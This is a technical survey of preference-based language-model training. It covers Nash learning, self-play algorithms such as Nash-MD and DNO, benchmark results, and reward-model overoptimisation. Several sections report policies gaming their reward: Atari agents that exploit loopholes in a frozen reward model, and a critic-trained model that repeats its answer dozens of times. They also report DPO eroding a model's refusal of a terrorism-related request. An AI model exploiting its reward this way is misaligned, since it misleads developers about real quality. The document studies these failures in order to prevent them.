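A better argument for Nash learning treats the rival policy as a stand-in for the one that would satisfy people most. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ · (u(y) − u(y′))), where κ sets how reliably people choose what they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

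No method can avoid distortion entirely, because comparisons reveal more about how many people prefer a response than about how strongly they prefer it. When κ = 4.6, people choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. Suppose response *a* has a utility of 1 for 10.5% of people and 0 for everyone else, while every other response has a utility of 0 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. Every pair of responses then splits 50–50, although *a* has 2.3 times the average utility of any other response. With one comparison per person, no algorithm can identify *a*.

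Nash learning does as well as this limit allows. Its worst-case distortion is

(κ / 2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

which is 2.34 at κ = 4.6, so the policy always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The proof uses the Nash guarantee directly. The policy wins at least half its comparisons with the utility-maximising policy, and a policy with far lower average utility could not. With a KL penalty, the same bound applies relative to policies no further from the reference.

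Without a KL constraint, the bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for reward-based RLHF is the square of this number, about 5.5, and its true worst case lies between the two. With a constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in κ. Their construction has three responses, a, b and c. For example, with κ = 4.6, 96% of people could give them utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 4% value only b, at 1. People then prefer a to b 70% of the time, and a has five times b's average utility. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, 4.9% of the time against 4.6%. If c makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data, comparisons with c determine the scores, and the reward model ranks b above a. That ranking does no harm if the policy can produce c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c and the constraint keeps it rare, reward maximisation favours b, while Nash learning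 compares a with b directly and favours a.

The exponential result requires comparison data that differ greatly from what the reference policy writes. Training on comparisons between a stronger model's responses could create such a mismatch, though rarely one so extreme. When the reference policy supplies the responses that people compare, as is common in RLHF, Gölz and colleagues show only that the worst case for reward-based training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning when κ is large. They leave open whether the gap is larger. All these figures are worst cases for a single prompt, and they concern average utility, which can be high while a minority does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups.

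## How is a Nash policy computed, and does it do better in tests?

A Nash policy appears on both sides of its own formula, so algorithms start from some other policy and repeatedly improve it against an opponent. The obvious opponent is the current policy, an approach called self-play, but the simplest form of self-play may never reach the Nash policy.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

In the three-response example with ε = 0.1, response 2 beats response 1 in 62% of comparisons, while response 1 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 2, each in 69%. The best reply to always writing 1 is always writing 2, the best reply to that is always writing 3, and the best reply to that is always writing 1. A policy that switches to the best reply every round therefore keeps cycling through the three responses, and in each round some other policy beats it at least 62% of the time.

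Smaller steps don't solve the problem. The usual small step is mirror descent, which maximises the win rate against the current policy minus a cost for moving away from it. With step size η, it gives

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) / Z

Suppose the Nash policy π* uses all three responses, so each of them wins exactly half its comparisons with π*. One step then changes the policy's divergence from π* by

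KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π* ‖ πₜ) = log E[exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))] − η/2, with y sampled from πₜ

A policy beats itself half the time, so the exponent averages η/2. The logarithm of the average exponential is at least the average exponent, so the change can't be negative, and the policy drifts outwards as it circles.

The average of the policies does much better. A model that picks evenly among the three fixed policies loses to any rival at most 52.5% of the time. With suitable step sizes, the average policy in self-play approaches the Nash policy even while the current one keeps circling. But to use that average, a developer would have to store every past policy and pick one at random for each prompt, which is impractical for large language models. Averaging the networks' weights takes fewer resources, but it doesn't produce the average of their probabilities. Developers therefore want the last policy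 itself to converge, which theorists call last-iterate convergence.

A KL penalty damps the circling by pulling every step back towards the reference policy. According to Munos and colleagues, Shani and colleagues (2024) proved last-iterate convergence for this penalised self-play in MTPO, an algorithm for conversations of several turns. When people compare whole conversations, the win rate is known only after the last turn, so the algorithm must assign credit to earlier turns, as in training on a final score. The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model, so the guarantee is weak.

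### The Nash-MD update

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, changes the opponent. Instead of the current policy, it uses a mixture m of the current policy and the reference policy:

mₜ(y) = πₜ(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) / Z

πₜ₊₁(y) = mₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mₜ)) / Z′

Penalised self-play also starts each step from this mixture, but it measures win rates against πₜ. Measuring them against mₜ instead yields a guarantee that doesn't depend on the reference policy's rarest response:

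KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ πₜ) + 2η²

Here π* is the Nash policy of the penalised game. Each step removes a fraction ηβ of the remaining divergence but can add up to 2η². With a fixed step size, the bound therefore levels off at 2η/β. If the step size shrinks as 2/(β(t + 2)), the divergence after T steps is at most

8 / (β² · (T + 1))

The penalty weight β is called τ in the paper. The next table shows the update applied with this schedule to the three-response example, with ε = 0.1, β = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy.

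| Steps taken | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.544 | 0.254 | 0.202 |
| 6 | 0.446 | 0.346 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.411 | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Penalised Nash policy | 0.411 | 0.335 | 0.254 |

Against the uniform policy, the three responses have win rates of 0.525, 0.475 and 0.500. These are in the same order as the Bradley-Terry scores of 0.10, −0.10 and 0, with gaps a quarter as large. The first step therefore produces the same policy as maximising that reward with a penalty weight of 0.2. In this example, Nash learning differs from reward maximisation only because the opponent changes. If the opponent stayed fixed, training would end after this step. But response 1 is now common, so response 2 becomes more valuable because it beats response 1.

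The bound is very loose here. It allows a divergence of 291 after ten steps, while the actual divergence is about 0.0002. The formula gives 12.5 for the β of 0.008 and the 10,000 steps that Munos and colleagues used on a language model, so the two policies could still be quite different. The proof also assumes that the win rates are exact and that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately.

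### The optimiser inside the game

A language model can't apply the update to every possible response, so Nash learning borrows an optimiser from another family. Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient method. It samples y from the current policy and y′ from the opponent, and moves the parameters in the direction

[P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))] · ∇log π(y|x)

This is REINFORCE with the KL penalty in the reward and a baseline of one half, which is the score of any response against itself. It needs no critic. If people are available during training, a person's verdict of 1 or 0 can replace the preference model's probability. This avoids the model's errors but makes the gradient noisier.

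In pure self-play, each response can serve as the other's opponent. Averaging their two gradients and leaving out the penalty gives

½ · (P(y ≻ y′) − ½) · ∇(log π(y) − log π(y′))

This is the P3O update with the gap in scores replaced by the win probability minus one half. The code for a Nash method can therefore be nearly identical to the code for a reward-based one.

Nash-MD-PG departs from the theory in several ways. It takes one gradient step per round instead of solving the update fully, and it treats the reference policy's share in the opponent as a separate setting. It also mixes the two models by averaging their logits at each token, which isn't quite the same as mixing the probabilities of whole responses.

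Other methods turn the update into a fitting problem. Taking logarithms of the plain self-play step for two responses and subtracting cancels Z, as in DPO:

log(πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y)) − log(πₜ₊₁(y′) / πₜ(y′)) = η · [P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ)]

Training can then push the left side towards the right. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) updates the policy according to win rates estimated from samples, while iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) uses a squared loss on compared pairs and does not require a win rate for each response.

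Direct Nash optimisation (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes both sides through the logistic function and fits them with a cross-entropy loss. Its practical version uses the DPO loss. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) that this is only an approximation. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the theoretical target for a pair can't exceed σ(1), or about 0.73, while the DPO loss treats the recorded winner as certain to win. Practical DNO keeps only pairs with a large gap in ratings to make that assumption more reasonable.

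Like OAPL, DNO resets its reference policy every round, so the penalty doesn't limit the total drift from the original model.

### Faster convergence without a penalty

A KL penalty makes the last policy converge, but to the Nash policy of a slightly different game. Chen and colleagues study an alternative called optimistic multiplicative weights, which needs no penalty. Each round, the algorithm takes a trial step using the previous round's win rates. It then measures win rates against the resulting policy, returns to the round's starting policy and takes the real step using the new win rates. The trial policy serves as a prediction of the opponent's next move, and responding to it counteracts the outward drift.

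They prove that, after an initial period, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, much faster than the 1/T rate of Nash-MD. The proof requires some Nash policy to give every response a positive probability, which would mean that every response wins half its comparisons with that policy. A language model's possible responses include gibberish, so the condition almost certainly fails. It fails even in the two-token example, where ac beats everything else.

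The tests used random games with 10 or 100 responses, not language models. The optimistic method converged steadily in the small games, while penalised methods levelled off at an error set by their penalty. SPPO and two other methods that solve an inner optimisation problem each round failed to converge with ten inner steps. This could also happen with language models, where developers can rarely solve each round accurately.

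### Responses the policy never tries

The guarantees for Nash-MD and the optimistic method assume known win rates, but in practice a policy learns only about responses that are sampled. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which INPO needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. With β = 0.01, their result implies at least a 90% chance of failure even after 1.8 billion samples.

This happens because the penalised Nash policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(win rate / β). At β = 0.01, a win rate that is higher by 0.25 increases a response's weight by a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion. The Nash policy may therefore rely on a response that the reference policy almost never generates, and nothing in self-play directs the search towards it.

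The proposed remedy, ENPO, adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one and trains a second policy to explore. This second policy generates responses on which the current policy and some plausible alternative disagree most, relative to how well existing data resolve that disagreement. ENPO's regret bound does not depend exponentially on 1/β. DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the search for an exploring policy with an approximation that needs less compute.

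The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three runs per setting. They included XPO, an exploratory version of online DPO that assumes the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, and GPT-4o mini judged Arena-Hard. These are average win rates in per cent:

| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6 | 36.4 |
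| XPO | – | 40.8 | 45.3 |
| INPO | Default | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| DENPO | Default | 44.3 | 50.7 |
| INPO | 8 times default | 26.8 | 17.7 |
| DENPO | 8 times default | 47.9 | 55.1 |

At the default step size, DENPO has no advantage over INPO. It does better only with larger steps and a weaker KL penalty, which make INPO collapse. The stabilising term could explain this as easily as the exploration could. The two methods also sampled different numbers of responses per prompt, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

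### Solving the game after training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) presents Best-of-Nash, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, it samples 64 responses and has a preference model compare every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons. It then uses linear programming to compute an exact Nash policy over the 64 responses and samples the answer from that policy. If one response beats all the others, the method returns that response.

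Nash Mirror Descent, a variant that needs less computation, replaces the linear program with optimistic self-play and averages the policies from all rounds. The average is easy to store here because each policy is a list of 64 probabilities.

The tests used 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the outputs with reference answers in both orders.

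| Method | TL;DR summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On summaries, using the Nash rule to choose among 64 responses performed as well as a DPO-trained version of the same model. The gains are large, but they combine any benefit from the Nash rule with the benefit of having 64 responses to choose from.

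The theory is of little use in this setting. Hosseini and colleagues bound the error by the preference model's error times a coverage number, which is one divided by the reference probability of the rarest possible response. With a preference model error of 0.1, 64 samples would satisfy the theorem only if every possible response had a reference probability of at least 19%.

### Nash-MD against a reward-based baseline

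Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models with Nash-MD-PG, varying how much of the reference policy they mixed into the opponent. They compared these with a model trained by RLHF, using a policy gradient and an ordinary reward model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model than those used in training, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

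| Reference policy's share in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

The model with a share of 0.125 also beat every other model in the study, which is encouraging because a Nash policy should hold up against many rivals. But 59.8% is the best result from several settings, and the dip at 0.25 suggests that results vary between training runs by more than the margin of error. Self-play, which also aims at the Nash policy, only tied with RLHF.

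The penalties also differed, with a weight of 0.05 relative to scores in RLHF and 0.008 relative to win probabilities in Nash learning. For closely matched responses, a 1-point difference in score corresponds to about 0.25 in win probability, so the RLHF weight is equivalent to about 0.0125 on the win-probability scale. By this measure, the Nash models were freer to move away from the reference policy. The conversion does not hold when one response is much better than the other, so no single pair of weights makes the penalties equal. Munos and colleagues say that a fair comparison is difficult and that they did not aim to show that one method is better.

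As the last row of the table shows, the model trained against the fixed reference policy beat that policy in only 94.3% of comparisons, while self-play won 98.3%, although training against a policy should produce the model that beats it most often. The paper suggests that the model overfitted to how the preference model scored responses against one opponent. The reward may also have saturated. Once a policy beats its opponent about 95% of the time, nearly every response earns close to the maximum, so the reward barely separates good responses from better ones. An opponent that changes during training keeps the contest close, which would be useful even if preferences contained no cycles.

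### The re-implementation of DNO

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt practical DNO from its published description. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o generated a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6. Training used pairs in which the better response scored at least 5 and led by at least 2 points, or by 1 when one of the policy's responses beat GPT-4o's. Later rounds also reused some pairs from earlier ones.

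The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as both opponent and judge.

| Model | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
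| Llama 3.1 70B, without DNO | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |

A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters improved its length-adjusted score from 6.8% to 18.4%, but its responses became more than five times as long.

A separate set of runs removed parts of the procedure:

| Version | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No GPT-4o responses | 37.0% | 40.9% |
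| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

Each removal lowers the length-adjusted win rate by 6 to 9 points, but the raw win rate mostly stays within a point of the full version's. The full version also produced the longest responses, averaging 5,324 characters, and nobody has validated the length adjustment for text that long. The last version, which dropped old pairs, started from a different checkpoint. It lost 9.9 points after adjustment and 3.5 in raw win rate compared with a run from that checkpoint, so the evidence for keeping old pairs is stronger than the evidence for the other parts.

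Sampling one, three, five or seven responses per prompt changed the score by at most 2.1 points, and varying the minimum rating gap from 1 to 5 changed it by at most 2.4. The rating-gap runs used different scripts and fewer training steps, and with the usual gap of 2 they scored 37.7%, 6.2 points below the full version above. The change of pipeline therefore mattered about as much as removing a component. Every figure comes from a single run.

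The larger worry is that GPT-4o wrote the sample answers, rated the candidates, served as the opponent and judged the result. Language models tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), whose measure of this bias averaged about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the outcome, and about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family. These figures come from other settings, so they can't be used to adjust the result here, but part of the gain may still come from the trained model learning to write more like GPT-4o.

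Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the rater cut the adjusted gain from 13.6 points to 8.4. GPT-4o was still the judge in those runs, so the smaller gain could mean that Llama rates less accurately or that GPT-4o gives higher scores to models trained on its own ratings. The team did not record which model had written the sample answers.

### Where the gains come from

The Nash objective differs most from reward maximisation when preferences form a cycle. In the DNO experiments, GPT-4o gave each response a single rating, so the preferences for a prompt always formed a ranking and never a cycle. Nan and colleagues took their training labels from a reward model, which also rules out cycles. INPO's lead over XPO therefore can't come from handling cyclic preferences. It more likely comes from the loss function or the sampling, since XPO drew half its responses from the reference policy.

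Fresh samples and a capable annotator explain most of these results without game theory. Tsai and colleagues describe practical DNO as an iterative form of DPO with a different way of building pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues also got large gains from DPO on fresh responses labeled by one reward model. DNO's theoretical guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but the tests evaluated only single checkpoints.

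The DNO experiments lack a control that trains on the first round's pairs for as many updates as the full procedure uses. Any advantage DNO kept over this control would come from sampling new responses in later rounds, so the comparison would measure the value of fresh responses but not of the Nash objective.

Testing the objective requires two training runs that differ only in the reward, with the same prompts, fresh responses, comparisons, loss function and number of updates. One run would reward each response with its measured win rate against the current policy, and the other with a Bradley-Terry score fitted to the same comparisons. Both should end equally far from the reference policy. Some prompts should have a measured preference cycle among their best responses, because the two runs should perform almost equally well on prompts without one.

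The evaluation would also have to change. AlpacaEval measures how often a model beats one fixed opponent, so the policy that scores highest is the best reply to that opponent, not the Nash policy. A more suitable test would train a new opponent against each finished model, have people or an unrelated model judge the matches, and record how often the new opponent wins.

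## What happens when the reward model changes or is wrong?

Earlier sections mostly assumed that the reward model is finished before policy training starts and that its scores are correct. Some developers instead keep collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model while the policy trains. This corrects some of the reward model's errors, but it also changes the rewards the policy is trained to maximize, which causes more trouble for methods that reuse old data.

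### Learning while the reward changes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which three processes ran at the same time. An agent acted in a simulated world and learned from predicted rewards, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the sum of those scores. Because the rewards would keep changing, the team preferred policy-gradient methods, which they expected to work despite these changes.

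For eight simulated robotics tasks, they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. With 700 human comparisons per task, the results nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which a program generated from the true reward, the results were slightly better than training on that reward. The paper suggests that the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which makes learning easier.

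In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", agents learned to play seven Atari games using advantage actor-critic (A2C) and 5,500 human comparisons per game. They improved a great deal on most games but often did worse than agents trained on the game's score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, human labels led to better results than training on the score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. People spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

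These methods tolerate a changing reward because they score fresh behaviour with the current reward model, update the policy and then discard the data. Only the critic's predictions still reflect old rewards, and they take time to adjust. With language models, retraining the reward model could also change the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which PPO's critic would then have to relearn.

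### Relabelling stored experience

A Q-learner usually stores its past experience in a replay buffer and learns from each step many times. If the buffer also stores the rewards, some of them come from reward models that the developers have since replaced.

Suppose an early reward model scores ac at 0 and ad at 2 in the two-token example, and a later one corrects the scores to 2 and 0. If half the stored copies of each response still carry the old score, the best-fitting values of c and d after a are both 1. These values no longer distinguish the best response from the worst. Relabelling removes the conflict by scoring the stored responses again with the newest reward model. The Q-function's estimates stay the same until further updates move them to 2 and 0.

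*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) showed that deep Q-learning can work when the replay buffer stores no rewards and the current reward model scores each batch as the learner draws it. The agent first imitated an expert's recorded games, then trained for 50 million steps using up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic.

The next table compares its game scores, without the expert's recordings, with those that Christiano and colleagues had obtained with policy gradients.

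| Game | Deep Q-learning, 6,800 comparisons | Policy gradient, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Neither method scores higher in every game. The policy-gradient agent scored nothing in Enduro because it rarely passes another car by chance, so the gaps in score partly reflect how well each algorithm suits each game. The table is still good evidence that a value-based learner can learn while its reward changes.

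The expert's recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Q*bert, the agent did better with recordings and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no recordings. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gives stronger evidence that reusing data saves feedback. Its method uses soft actor-critic, which trains a policy against a learned Q-function and can learn from old experience. Whenever the reward model changes, the method relabels all of that experience with the new rewards. Before asking for any comparisons, it has the agent explore without a reward so that the first clips show varied behaviour.

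On three simulated walking and running tasks, the relabelling method trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method rebuilt with PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. The two methods also differed in early exploration and in how they chose clips to compare, so the gap can't be attributed to data reuse alone. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved performance considerably.

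Relabelling should take relatively little compute for language models, because scoring a stored response takes one pass through the reward model, while writing a new one takes a pass through the language model for each token. Relabelling corrects the scores, but the stored responses still come from older policies. Changing the reward model doesn't affect the human comparisons used in DPO, but if the winners were picked using a reward model, developers would have to label the pairs again.

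### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy can raise its reward model score by producing better responses or ones that the reward model overrates. Overoptimisation is the stage when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Suppose the reward model in the two-token example scores bd at 2.5 instead of 1 and scores the other responses correctly. The next table shows the optimal policy's average rewards as the KL penalty weakens.

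| β | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.46 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.01 |

At first, training mostly moves probability away from ad, which really is bad, so the true reward rises. Later it moves probability from ac to the overrated bd, and the gain disappears.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of people and supplied the "gold" score. It labelled comparisons for smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and PPO then trained a policy on a smaller model's score. With d as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the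 gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d · (α − β_RL · log d)

where α and β_RL are constants fitted to each reward model, and β_RL isn't the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β_RL − 1). By this formula, it is back at its starting level once the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the bigger policy didn't exploit the reward model faster.

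The reward model must have larger or more systematic errors on some of the responses that the policy moves towards, because random error in the scores can't explain the decline. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in measured reward is real on average, so the noise makes training less effective but never makes more training harmful.

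Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is a relevant answer to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

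σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Comparisons can at best identify the top response among those they cover, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with more draws. The useful divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, so doubling a large dataset increases it by about 0.69 nats. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on improvement by only about 40%, if every response were relevant to every prompt.

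Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more divergence than such selection to achieve the same gain, so developers can't use the same divergence budget for PPO.

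### The same weakness in four kinds of training

Policy-gradient and actor-critic methods find the reward model's errors by sampling. If the policy samples a response that the reward model overrates, the update makes that response more likely. Gao and colleagues measured this effect directly, though only with a model in place of human judges.

Q-learning should be more exposed to error, because it also favors actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose ten tokens are each worth 1 and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will average 1.77. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by choosing the best action with one network and estimating its value with another.

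Ibarz and colleagues used double Q-learning but didn't measure overestimation, so the claim that the two kinds of error compound rests on reasoning rather than measurement. They did measure exploitation of the reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained from scratch on a frozen reward model found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

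DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall in performance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, using seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. With weak penalties, the best result often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. Win rates fell less with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one, and at 6.9 billion parameters they fell little or not at all.

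The usual training statistics did not reliably show when the policy was getting worse. The accuracy with which DPO's implicit reward picked the preferred response was almost unrelated to the policy's win rate. As the probability of preferred responses fell, win rates first improved and got worse only beyond a certain point.

It matters more which responses gain the lost probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues in which a small Gemma model at first refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency. DPO moved probability away from refusals, and the model began to comply. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces such failures to the implicit reward, because the loss does not normalise it over responses missing from the data. That explanation agrees with the counterexamples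 about data coverage, but it is harder to test than the decline in win rates.

Nash learning can exploit a flawed preference model in much the same way. At the β of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, overestimating a response's win rate by 5 percentage points multiplies its weight in the exact Nash policy by about 520. For evenly matched responses, the equivalent error in a reward score multiplies the response's weight by about 55 at the β of 0.05 they used for RLHF. Win rates can't exceed 100%, but that limit gives little protection when β is so small. Self-play doesn't expose the error, because the same preference model evaluates both players' responses.

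Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, tested whether staying near the reference policy helps. They added a penalty to SPPO, the self-play method that fits win rates, which otherwise has no lasting tie to the original model. The preference model had only 0.4 billion parameters. These are win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

| Model | SPPO | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 28.5% | 35.4% |
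| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 50.5% | 51.8% |

The gains are large for two of the three models, plausibly because the penalty limited overoptimisation. The headline results don't establish this, since they don't show the small preference model rating outputs higher while an independent judge rated them lower. The penalty could also have helped by making the updates more stable.

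### A frozen critic as the only reward

A critic can also be overoptimised if it supplies the reward. In *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO and a verifiable reward, then froze the critic. In a second stage, they replaced the answer checker with the critic's prediction at the end of each response, corrected for a bias towards short responses. They used this prediction as the only reward, with no KL penalty.

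Accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems rose from 21.2% to a peak of 29.2%, compared with a peak of 25.0% for PPO with the answer checker. The 29.2% figure is the highest of many noisy tests on 30 problems, and correcting for this lowers it to 25.7%. Accuracy then fell to 16.2%, below its level at the start of the second stage, as responses began repeating their answers. Responses stated their answer 1.8 times on average at the start and 68 times near the end, when almost all of them reached the length limit.

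On the training problems, the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout, so a developer watching only that gap, the usual sign of overoptimisation, would have noticed nothing. An earlier run without the length correction failed in the familiar way, with responses becoming 73% shorter within 100 steps and the critic's average score rising to 0.70 above the true success rate.

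Turning the corrected score into a pass or a fail stopped the collapse, because raising the score of a response that already passes earns no extra reward. Three such runs lasted more than 300 steps, and over their last ten tests they averaged 22.1% on AIME, against 22.5% for PPO with the checker. However, they did not reach the higher peak of the runs that used the corrected score directly. The cut-off also became too lenient as the policy changed, and by step 300 the share of responses that passed was about 5 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

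Li and colleagues worked with answers that were either right or wrong, and their critic had been trained on about 563,000 checked responses. A reward model of human preferences has no such check and no natural threshold for an acceptable response. Their result is therefore more useful as a warning about frozen scores than as a guide to preference training.

### How well do the remedies work?

The KL penalty is the standard remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with and without it had equal gold scores at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings. The gains reported by Tang and colleagues don't contradict this, because they compared finished models rather than models at equal divergence. A penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish a real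 improvement from a response that the reward model overrates, so developers still need an independent judge to determine when to stop training.

The choice of divergence affects which departures from the reference policy are penalised most. Tang and colleagues found that a stronger forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference policy's responses, shortened the output, while the usual reverse KL raised the raw win rate. A combination of the two worked best for Mistral. For DPO, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with one chosen to stop preferred responses from losing probability. It reports less overoptimisation than DPO in summarisation and competitive results on standard benchmarks. These results are promising for DPO, but changing the divergence cannot correct wrong preference labels.

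Pessimism lowers a response's score where the reward model is uncertain. One way to estimate that uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and see where their scores differ. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this approach as practical. In the example above, if three reward models scored bd at 2.5, 1 and 1, taking the lowest score would remove the error. But the lowest score would still contain the error if all three models had learned the same mistake, such as scoring long responses too highly.

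In principle, pessimism is better targeted than a KL penalty because it lets the policy move freely where data are plentiful. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the right responses. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in their study's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", which is probably the fairest expectation.

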